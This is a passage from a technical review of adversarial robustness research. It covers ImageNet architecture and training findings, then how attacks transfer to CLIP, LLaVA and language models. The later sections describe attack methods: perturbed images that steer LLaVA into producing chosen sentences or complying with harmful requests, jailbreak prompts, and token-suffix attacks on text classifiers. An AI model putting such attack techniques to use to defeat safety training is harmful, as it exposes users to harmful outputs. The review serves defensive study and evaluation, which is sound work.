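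The larger training set is the most likely reason. Mądry and colleagues' wide network fitted the attacked CIFAR-10 images almost perfectly, with a training loss of 0.0218. The ResNet-50 in *Smooth Adversarial Training* still had a loss of 2.71 after 100 epochs on ImageNet. Part of that difference arises because ImageNet has more classes, but a network with such a high loss is not memorising its training images, so it can still use more capacity. No one has fitted scaling laws for ImageNet like those for CIFAR-10, so the best balance between network size and training length is unknown.

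### Smooth activations

Smooth activation functions help more consistently on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where SiLU can help or hurt. *Smooth Adversarial Training* tests why smoothness helps by keeping ReLU in a ResNet-50 but replacing its gradient with that of a smooth function, either only when computing the attack, only when updating the weights, or in both places. It trains with a single-step attack and tests with 200 steps of PGD.

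| Change to the ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU) | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth gradient for the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Smooth gradient for the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Smooth gradient for both | 68.9% | 36.9% |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 69.7% | 42.3% |

Better gradients thus improve both the attack and the weight updates. A second experiment used ELU, an activation function that is smooth only when its parameter α is 1. Raising α to 2 gave ELU a kink at zero and lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points. The same change lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points in a version of ELU that is smooth at every α.

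Peng and colleagues also found that SiLU helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but by 3.48 points instead of 9.3. They used a much shorter training schedule, which may explain the difference, since Huang found on CIFAR-10 that smooth functions did better with long training than with short. Both ImageNet studies used single-step attacks in these tests, so the gain from SiLU alone could be different with multi-step training.

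Learnable activations gave opposite results on the two datasets. On CIFAR-10 with additional images, a learnable version of SiLU was more robust than the ordinary one. On ImageNet, two learnable versions scored 0.31 and 1.85 points lower than ordinary SiLU.

### Filter size and batch normalisation

Larger filters are another change that helps on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues raised the PGD accuracy of ResNet-50 from 30.43% to 34.67% by using 7-by-7 instead of 3-by-3 filters. Huang had found no general benefit from larger filters on CIFAR-10, except when the images were enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels. The best filter size therefore seems to depend on image resolution.

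Batch normalisation caused a problem on ImageNet that does not appear on CIFAR-10. Xie and Yuille found that a ResNet-152 trained on batches of mixed clean and attacked images reached 20.9% robust accuracy, compared with 39.2% when trained on attacked images alone. They suspected that the statistics of the two kinds of image differ too much for one set of averages to fit either. With mixed training, robust accuracy rose to 38.3% when each kind had its own batch normalisation, and to 39.0% with group normalisation.

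The problem disappeared at half the budget, 8/255, so it probably matters little at the usual 4/255. The result also doesn't show that batch normalisation is harmful in ordinary adversarial training, which uses only attacked images.

### Depth, width and the last stage

The preference for deeper, narrower networks with a small last stage also holds on ImageNet. In *Robust Principles*, Peng and colleagues found this in searches that used single-step training. They then trained their complete designs with multi-step attacks and tested them with AutoAttack.

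| Standard network | Parameters (millions), standard → modified | Standard | Modified | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 → 26 | 34.96% | 44.14% | 9.18 |
| ResNet-101 | 45 → 46 | 39.78% | 46.26% | 6.48 |
| WRN-101-2 | 127 → 104 | 42.00% | 48.94% | 6.94 |

The gains on CIFAR-10 were mostly one to three points, but the modified networks also use SiLU, squeeze-and-excitation and different first layers. The layout accounted for only about a third of the gain in the single-step experiments, and its share with multi-step training is unknown.

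On CIFAR-10, the gain shrank to 0.38 points with the strongest training recipe. It could also shrink on ImageNet, but testing this would require training both the standard and the modified networks with one of the newer recipes described below.

### Robust overfitting

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 often peaks partway through training and then falls, while the network keeps improving on attacked training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. They trained a wide residual network for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut and ended at 48.6%. Clean accuracy meanwhile rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so measuring only clean accuracy would miss the decline.

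Making the network wider raised robust accuracy but did not prevent the decline. Early stopping prevented it. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point for a PreActResNet-18 using 1,000 images held out from the training set, and the model reached 53.1% robust accuracy, close to the best result at any point in training, 53.3%. With early stopping, plain adversarial training also did as well as TRADES. Two methods are therefore hard to compare if one result comes from the best epoch and the other from the last.

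Rice and colleagues' ImageNet result is weaker evidence, although it looks even worse. They continued training a released ResNet-50 instead of training from scratch. Its robust accuracy first rose to 37.3%, then fell to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, which did not happen on CIFAR-10. A network that overfits attacked images should not lose so much accuracy on clean ones, so unstable training may explain much of the drop.

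A result in *Smooth Adversarial Training* looks more like the CIFAR-10 pattern. Training a ResNet-50 with ReLU for 200 epochs instead of 100 lowered the training loss and raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points, but reduced robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

Using heavy data augmentation, Singh and colleagues extended training from 50 to 300 epochs for six networks, and all six gained between 2.0 and 5.7 points of robust accuracy. So although robust overfitting can occur on ImageNet, it is avoidable, much as synthetic images made very long training useful on CIFAR-10.

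### Collapse in single-step training

Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of PGD robustness in single-step training, differs from robust overfitting, which shows up only on new images. Wong and colleagues found that catastrophic overfitting also affects the training images, so a PGD test on a few of them can detect it.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that adversarial training made ImageNet networks robust to single-step attacks, but some networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute the change to each image, and the networks had learned to recognise the label from that change. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks also did better on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, but had zero accuracy under PGD.

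Starting the attack from a random point makes collapse less likely. According to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), this works because the resulting changes are shorter on average. A single-step attack treats the loss as linear, which is more accurate over a short distance. Collapse still occurs with larger budgets or longer training. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

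Single-step training can also collapse on ImageNet. Peng and colleagues saw this when they made their networks very deep, and when they reduced the filters in the first layer of a ResNet-50 from 7 by 7 to 5 by 5 or 3 by 3. But training did not collapse when Singh and colleagues used 3-by-3 filters in the first layers of a ConvNeXt. Single-step training gave 46.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, only 1.1 points less than two-step training. They started from a network already trained on clean images, which may have made training more stable. A design that fails in a search that uses single-step training may therefore work well with a different training method.

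### ConvNeXt and transformers ahead of wide residual networks

Wide residual networks do not lead on ImageNet. The table shows AutoAttack results at 4/255, most of which Singh and colleagues collected. The entries for XCiT-S12 and the first ConvNeXt-T come from Debenedetti and colleagues, and the entry for Swin-B comes from another group. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows and lowers the resolution in stages.

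| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Attack steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 100 | 3 | 65.88% | 33.18% |
| WRN-50-2 | 69 | 100 | 3 | 68.82% | 38.12% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26 | 110 | 1 | 72.34% | 41.78% |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 110 | 3 | 70.58% | 44.12% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 110 | 1 | 71.60% | 44.40% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 23 | 300 | 2 | 72.56% | 48.08% |
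| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 29 | 300 | 3 | 72.70% | 50.16% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 100 | 3 | 73.46% | 48.92% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 87 | 250 | 2 | 76.30% | 54.66% |
| Swin-B | 88 | 300 | 3 | 76.16% | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 89 | 250 | 3 | 75.18% | 56.28% |

ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem scores 12 points higher than WRN-50-2 and has less than half as many parameters. But the two networks differ as much in training as in architecture. Singh and colleagues started from networks already trained on clean ImageNet images, used heavy augmentation and trained for longer. They added these changes one at a time, using two-step attacks throughout.

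| Training | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + clean-trained starting weights | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Better training raised ConvNeXt-T's robustness by 11.5 points without the stem change. When trained from scratch, ConvNeXt-T was slightly less robust than the larger WRN-50-2. A wide residual network trained with the full recipe might therefore come much closer to ConvNeXt, but Singh and colleagues did not test one.

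RobArch-S is a better test of the architecture because it is a residual network with an improved layout and blocks. It scores only 0.28 points below the first ConvNeXt-T in the comparison table, but it was trained with three attack steps instead of one and needs 40% more computation per image (6.3 billion multiplications versus 4.5 billion). ConvNeXt's main advantage over a well-designed residual network may therefore be efficiency.

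ConvNeXt also doesn't follow several rules from the ResNet-50 experiments. It has one activation function per block instead of three, and Peng and colleagues report that this change lowered ResNet-50's average PGD accuracy from 30.43% to 24.84%. Its last stage is not especially short either. Rules found by changing one part of a ResNet-50 at a time evidently don't apply to every kind of network.

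Starting from clean-trained weights also changed how well heavy augmentation worked. Debenedetti and colleagues had found that light augmentation worked better and that heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt's training fail. Singh and colleagues saw the same failure when they started from random weights. With clean-trained weights, heavy augmentation added about five points to both ConvNeXts, but it made little difference to the ViTs unless they were trained for longer.

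### The convolutional stem

The usual ViT stem cuts the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and the ConvNeXt stem cuts it into patches of 4 by 4. Singh and colleagues replaced both stems with a few overlapping convolutions that lower the resolution gradually. After 300 epochs, the change added 4.1 points to ViT-S but only 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T, perhaps because ConvNeXt's patches were already small.

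The stem made a much larger difference under attacks that the networks had not trained on, though Singh and colleagues do not know why. ConvNeXt-T's accuracy rose from 38.0% to 48.4% under l-2 attacks with a budget of 2, and from 14.9% to 24.5% under l-1 attacks, which limit the sum of all changes, with a budget of 75.

Part of the gain from the new stem may come from additional training. No clean-trained weights existed for networks with this stem, so Singh and colleagues first trained them on clean images for another 100 epochs. But the stem also improved ConvNeXt-T's robustness to l-2 attacks by 11.3 points when all training started from scratch, so additional training can't be the whole explanation. The stem helped large networks less, adding 1.5 points for ConvNeXt-B under l-2 attacks.

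Which of the two leading designs does better depends on the attack. With convolutional stems and 250 epochs of two-step training, ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points ahead of ViT-B under the l-infinity attack used in training, but ViT-B was ahead by 7.2 points under l-2 attacks and 8.7 points under l-1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, too, the ViT's lead over a wide residual network was larger under an l-2 attack that neither had trained on.

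### Image resolution

Testing a network on larger images than it was trained on can make it more robust, even though the attack can then change more pixel values. Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-B at 224 by 224 pixels and tested it at 256 by 256, which raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. At a budget of 8/255, the gain was 0.6 points, and testing at 288 pixels lowered robust accuracy below its level at 224.

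In Huang's experiment on CIFAR-10, enlarging the images to 128 by 128 pixels had the opposite effect and reduced robust accuracy. This is probably because enlarging a 32-pixel image adds no detail, while an ImageNet photograph usually has more detail than a 224-pixel copy can show.

### The largest models and the leaderboard

The strongest networks are larger still. ARES, a collection of robust models and evaluations, provides results for four networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) checked these results independently in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*.

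| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B | 87 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 197 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Swin-L's 2.2-point lead over ConvNeXt-L is uncertain with only 1,000 images, and the smaller Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B are practically equal. ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker augmentation than the other three, so its low score is not a fair measure of residual networks.

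The ImageNet table on RobustBench is smaller than the one for CIFAR-10. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 robust models, averaging 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy. Released weights also affect which models appear in this table. Reznik and colleagues found that the 24 highest-ranked models in February 2025 included the ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L discussed above, their two smaller versions, and three models built from the large ones.

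An architecture that outperforms another on ImageNet may not do so on small images. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXts for a perturbation budget of 8/255, first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, and compared them with the XCiT transformers of Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Networks | ImageNet, ConvNeXt | ImageNet, XCiT | CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | CIFAR-10, XCiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.6% | 25.0% | 55.97% | 56.14% |
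| Large | 33.2% | 28.7% | 58.17% | 57.58% |

The ConvNeXts' lead of about four and a half points on ImageNet almost disappeared on CIFAR-10, although they kept higher clean accuracy. Both the ConvNeXts and the models they were compared with are far below the best wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, which were trained on millions of synthetic images.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely state how accurate the same network would be without adversarial training. Bunzel compared 184 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary versions of their architectures. For 94 of the models, no result existed for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a similar one.

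| Dataset and l-infinity budget | Average clean accuracy lost, all matches | Exact matches only | Number of exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points | 41 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points | 10 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points | 30 |

The CIFAR-100 figure is the least certain because it changes by 3.5 points without the approximate matches. These matches can also understate the loss. For WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel used the 95.34% clean accuracy of WRN-40-8 as the reference, which is lower than the 96.00% used for the much smaller WRN-28-10. The two accuracies come from experiments with different image preprocessing, so the reference for WRN-70-16 is probably too low.

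The averages for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are similar, but the ImageNet models are tested on perturbations only half as large. Robustness to perturbations of the same size would reduce accuracy more on ImageNet. The averages also combine old and new models that were trained in very different ways.

Comparisons within one study show more clearly how the loss of clean accuracy depends on the network. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.8% to 69.7%, a loss of 7.1 points. EfficientNet-L1, a much larger convolutional network, lost only 1.9 points, from 84.1% to 82.2%. Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks lost less clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

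### More training data and human judgement

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 existing vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the attack success rate by about 3.2%, much less than a tenfold increase in model size did. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. The study did not test worst-case attacks, so its results don't predict how much additional data would help adversarial training on ImageNet.

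Higher robust accuracy also does not seem to make a network classify images more like a person. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of the four ARES networks disagreed. For one picture, for example, one network favoured "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

Each network agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to test it, while the majority choice of the other participants agreed with them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The design fixes the average at about 50%, because the two networks being compared always gave opposite answers and each person could agree with only one. It is more informative that no network stood out. Swin-L was no closer to human judgement than ResNet-101, although its robust accuracy is 20 points higher.

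Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were designed to be difficult for robust networks, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

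## What do small image classifiers show about vision-language and language models?

The testing methods developed on CIFAR-10 also apply to much larger models, and so do some broad patterns, such as the benefit of adversarial training on more data. There is no evidence that the numerical rules for depth, width or compute carry over. Because even CIFAR-10 remains unsolved, some authors infer that general models will stay vulnerable. That inference is stronger for models that accept images than for those that accept only text.

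### The pessimistic inference

Bartoldson and colleagues begin their scaling study by warning that if a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 still has no strong defence, making foundation models robust "may be impractical or even impossible". Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave AI alignment researchers a similar warning in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Researchers in the field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years, and the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had levelled off. Between 2020 and 2025 it rose by about nine points, from 65.87% to 74.97%.

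The argument works only if the larger problem includes the smaller one. Carlini also makes this point, and advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. A model that accepts images does have the same problem as an image classifier, since an attacker can alter the image within the usual limit on pixel changes. A text-only model has a different problem, which could be harder or easier.

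Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that it is harder. Carlini is a co-author, so the two warnings are not independent. The table summarises the differences that *Position* describes.

| | CIFAR-10 classifier | General language model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose one of ten classes | Respond to any request |
| Threat | Small changes to pixel values | Any prompt, and sometimes changes to the model itself |
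| Data | 50,000 known, separate images | Huge text collections, often secret and full of near-duplicates |
| Failure | A wrong class | A harmful or unauthorised output, which may be a matter of judgement |

Some of these differences could make defence easier. A shortage of training images limits robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and larger models have far more data. A language model that must never give out certain information may also have a simpler goal than a classifier that must name every image correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Developers can also add filters around a model, while the CIFAR-10 benchmark tests a network on its own. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but warn that they are too complex to test rigorously.

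Scores on CIFAR-10 also understate how close it is to being solved, because people misread some of the attacked images. Slow progress on it is good evidence that even a precisely defined problem can remain unsolved after years of work. It doesn't show how robust a much larger model can become, which needs direct tests.

### How an image encoder feeds a language model

Most direct tests on vision-language models involve CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which turn images and texts into vectors. Training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. To classify an image $x$, a user writes a short text $t_k$ for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class

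$$\arg\max_k\; \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k)),$$

where cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. This is zero-shot classification, because CLIP needs no training on those particular classes.

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, uses only the image encoder. A small projection network converts the encoder's output into vectors like those a language model uses for words. The language model takes these vectors and the user's question as input and generates an answer. An attacker with full access can compute the gradient through all three parts back to the pixels and use it to find a small change to the image that makes the right answer less likely.

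Systems that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) created attacked images using OpenFlamingo and then showed them to LLaVA, which also uses CLIP but has a different language model. LLaVA's CIDEr score, which measures how well its descriptions of photographs agree with captions written by people and can exceed 100, fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Increasing the input resolution or the size of the language model may not help. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes earlier PGD experiments in which neither change improved robustness.

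### Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only LLaVA's encoder and left the rest unchanged. The new encoder therefore had to produce nearly the same vectors as the old one on clean images. Their method, FARE, minimises

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder and $z$ the attacked image. FARE needs no labels. An older method, TeCoA, instead trains CLIP to assign attacked ImageNet images to their correct classes. In this study, both methods used ten-step PGD and two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute for training the original CLIP.

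A more robust encoder made the whole system more robust. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's caption score was 3.1 with the original encoder, 35.3 with TeCoA and 40.9 with FARE. In a separate test, an attacker tried to make LLaVA produce one of six chosen sentences, and succeeded in all 150 attempts against the original encoder but in none against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. However, FARE reduced average zero-shot accuracy on 13 other datasets from 73.1% to 61.1%.

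A robust encoder also can't make up for weak safety training in the language model. With its original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when the image was clean and 24 when it was attacked at 16/255. With the robust FARE encoder, it complied with 13 and 15. FARE removed most of the attack's effect, but LLaVA still complied with about a third of the requests.

### Adversarial training from the start

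In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a CLIP model from scratch. They are a different group from the one that trained the WRN-70-16. Their attack changed each image so that it matched the wrong captions. They trained on about 5.8 billion samples from a collection of web images. To save compute, they used 112 by 112 pixel images and two attack steps for 89% of the samples. The table compares the resulting model, ΔCLIP, with the fine-tuned encoders.

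| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | LLaVA captions, clean | LLaVA captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.6% | 0.0% | 121.7 | 4.4 |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 94.0 | 41.1 |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 106.8 | 52.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 120.1 | 100.1 |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet is 17.5 points above TeCoA's and almost 25 points above FARE's, although Wang and colleagues ran only two gradient attacks from AutoAttack. Its robustness ranged from 88.0% on car models to 5.0% on satellite images. At 8/255, LLaVA's caption score with ΔCLIP fell to 76.4, so the problem is far from solved. The result shows that large-scale adversarial training of an encoder is practical, at least for an organisation that can run hundreds of processors for a week.

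ΔCLIP is larger than the other encoders in the table, which may explain part of its lead. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares encoders of equal size. Its AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as the original CLIP encoder and the FARE version. The next table shows LLaVA's results at 8/255, averaged over two caption datasets and four question datasets. The single attack tries to steer the model away from one correct caption or answer. The stronger attack uses several correct captions or answers, then attacks the images on which it has not yet succeeded again at higher numerical precision.

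| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, single attack | Captions, stronger attack | Questions, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 | 10.1% |
| FARE | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-G | Web images with text, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 56.3 | 34.4 | 22.4% |
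| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with text | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 25.9% |

AdvXLCLIP-L scored three times as high as FARE on captions under the stronger attack, so encoder size can't be the main reason for the advantage of large-scale training. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images with text matters more than scale alone. Their experiment doesn't separate the effects of text and scale, because the ImageNet-only encoder was smaller and was trained on far less data. They also tried to map the features of robust ImageNet classifiers, including a wide ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt-L, into CLIP's vector space. These classifiers had much weaker zero-shot robustness than the encoders trained on web images with text.

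Both groups then tried adversarial training on the whole of LLaVA. It failed with the original CLIP encoder. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and scores under the stronger attack were zero. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised question-answering accuracy under the stronger attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and the caption score from 41.6 to 43.5. These gains are small compared with the gain from using the robust encoder.

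### Why text has no pixel budget

A pixel value can change by 8/255 without anyone noticing. Text consists of separate tokens, which are words or parts of words, so every change replaces, adds or removes at least one token. *Robustifying Language Models with Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) explains that attacks on text therefore alter characters, words or sentences while trying to preserve the meaning. Whether the meaning has survived is a matter of judgement, so a program can't enforce it by capping a distance, as it can with pixel changes.

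The pixel budget is also meant to keep the correct class the same, so that a changed answer must be a mistake. Many attacks on language models don't need a limit for this purpose. A jailbreak, for example, is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. Rando and colleagues point out that the harmful output is a failure whatever the prompt was, so there is no reason to stay close to an original prompt.

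Researchers can set an artificial limit on changes to text, such as ten added tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this limit allows $10^{50}$ different additions, and an attacker cannot follow a gradient smoothly from one to the next. Carlini suggests that text may be harder to test than images but easier to defend, because it has far fewer dimensions.

### Size and adversarial training in language models

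In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used limits of this kind. They turned Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 14 billion) into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. The attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to the end of the text. They measured attack success as the share of correct answers that became wrong under attack.

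Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust only on some tasks. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also reports that robustness did not rise steadily with size across three reward models, which score other models' answers. The model with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 and 8 billion.

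Adversarial training was much more reliable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples and trained on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and clean ones. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute. The exponent of about 0.60 in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* comes from a reanalysis of this experiment. With that exponent, a model ten times larger needs about four times the compute for its defence, a smaller share of its training budget.

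Attackers also benefit from more compute. At any given model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than double the compute to keep a 2% success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that very large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Their suggestion extrapolates from classifiers facing a few known attacks. Models trained against attacks that add text to the end of the input did not reliably resist the same kind of attack at the start, whatever their size.

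Language models can also use more compute on a difficult input, which the standard image classifiers cannot do. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer. Attack success fell in most tests, often towards zero, without adversarial training. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found the same benefit in open models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when attackers could access the reasoning steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it may add to adversarial training rather than replace it.

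### Evaluation practice

The best-supported lesson from CIFAR-10 is to adapt the attack to the defence. Carlini showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 92% clean accuracy. The defence distorted the gradient so that the usual attack made the classifier more accurate. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

Vision-language models also need to be tested with strong attacks. FARE's caption score fell from 39.0 under a single attack to 13.0 under the stronger one. Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to the image made an ordinary LLaVA about as robust as the specially trained models, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies. But they report that this protection fails against a fully adaptive attacker with complete access.

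The principle applies to text better than the tools do. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks are harder on text because the search methods are weak and require a lot of computation. A defence may therefore survive only because the attack is poor. Rando and colleagues add that people still find better attacks than automated search does, and that companies update closed models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. In vision, adaptive attacks broke more than 50 published defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that fewer researchers will do such checks on language models because of the resources required. A failed attack on a language model is thus weaker evidence of robustness than a failed AutoAttack run on a CIFAR network.

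### Data, size and clean performance

The benefit of more training data carries over well to image encoders, as the results for ΔCLIP and AdvXLCLIP-L show. Model size has a smaller effect in these encoders. Moving from AdvXLCLIP-L to the larger AdvXLCLIP-H raised the average caption score under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 44.2. In language models, size helps more consistently when combined with adversarial or safety training, much as extra capacity in a CIFAR network helps little against attacks without adversarial training.

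The loss of clean performance from adversarial training is less general. It was large when Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP briefly on ImageNet, and almost absent in ΔCLIP. Adversarial training of the whole LLaVA system, starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, reduced the clean caption score from 96.1 to 92.1. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved in Howe and colleagues' text classifiers, but their tasks may be too narrow to show a loss that would appear in a general assistant.

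### Numerical design rules

No study has tested the recommended depth-to-width ratios on CLIP encoders or language models. Most of the ratios can't be calculated for these models, because the ratios rely on widening factors or separate stages, and a standard transformer has one width throughout and no stages. The advice to shrink the last stage therefore doesn't apply to a standard transformer either.

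Training settings don't transfer directly either. Training on CIFAR-10 usually uses ten attack steps, but Malik and colleagues got their best LLaVA results with three. The caption score was 42.1 with one step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five, so the number of steps mattered little.

The closest numerical match between image classifiers and language models is in how to divide training compute between network size and data. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend increasing both at about the same rate, and they note that this agrees with an earlier result for ordinary language models. But that result comes from training without attacks, and Howe and colleagues did not measure the best division for adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and architectures, such as vision transformers on ImageNet. For language models, the survey *Robustness in Large Language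 Models* (2025) lists the effect of architecture on robustness among the questions that remain poorly understood.
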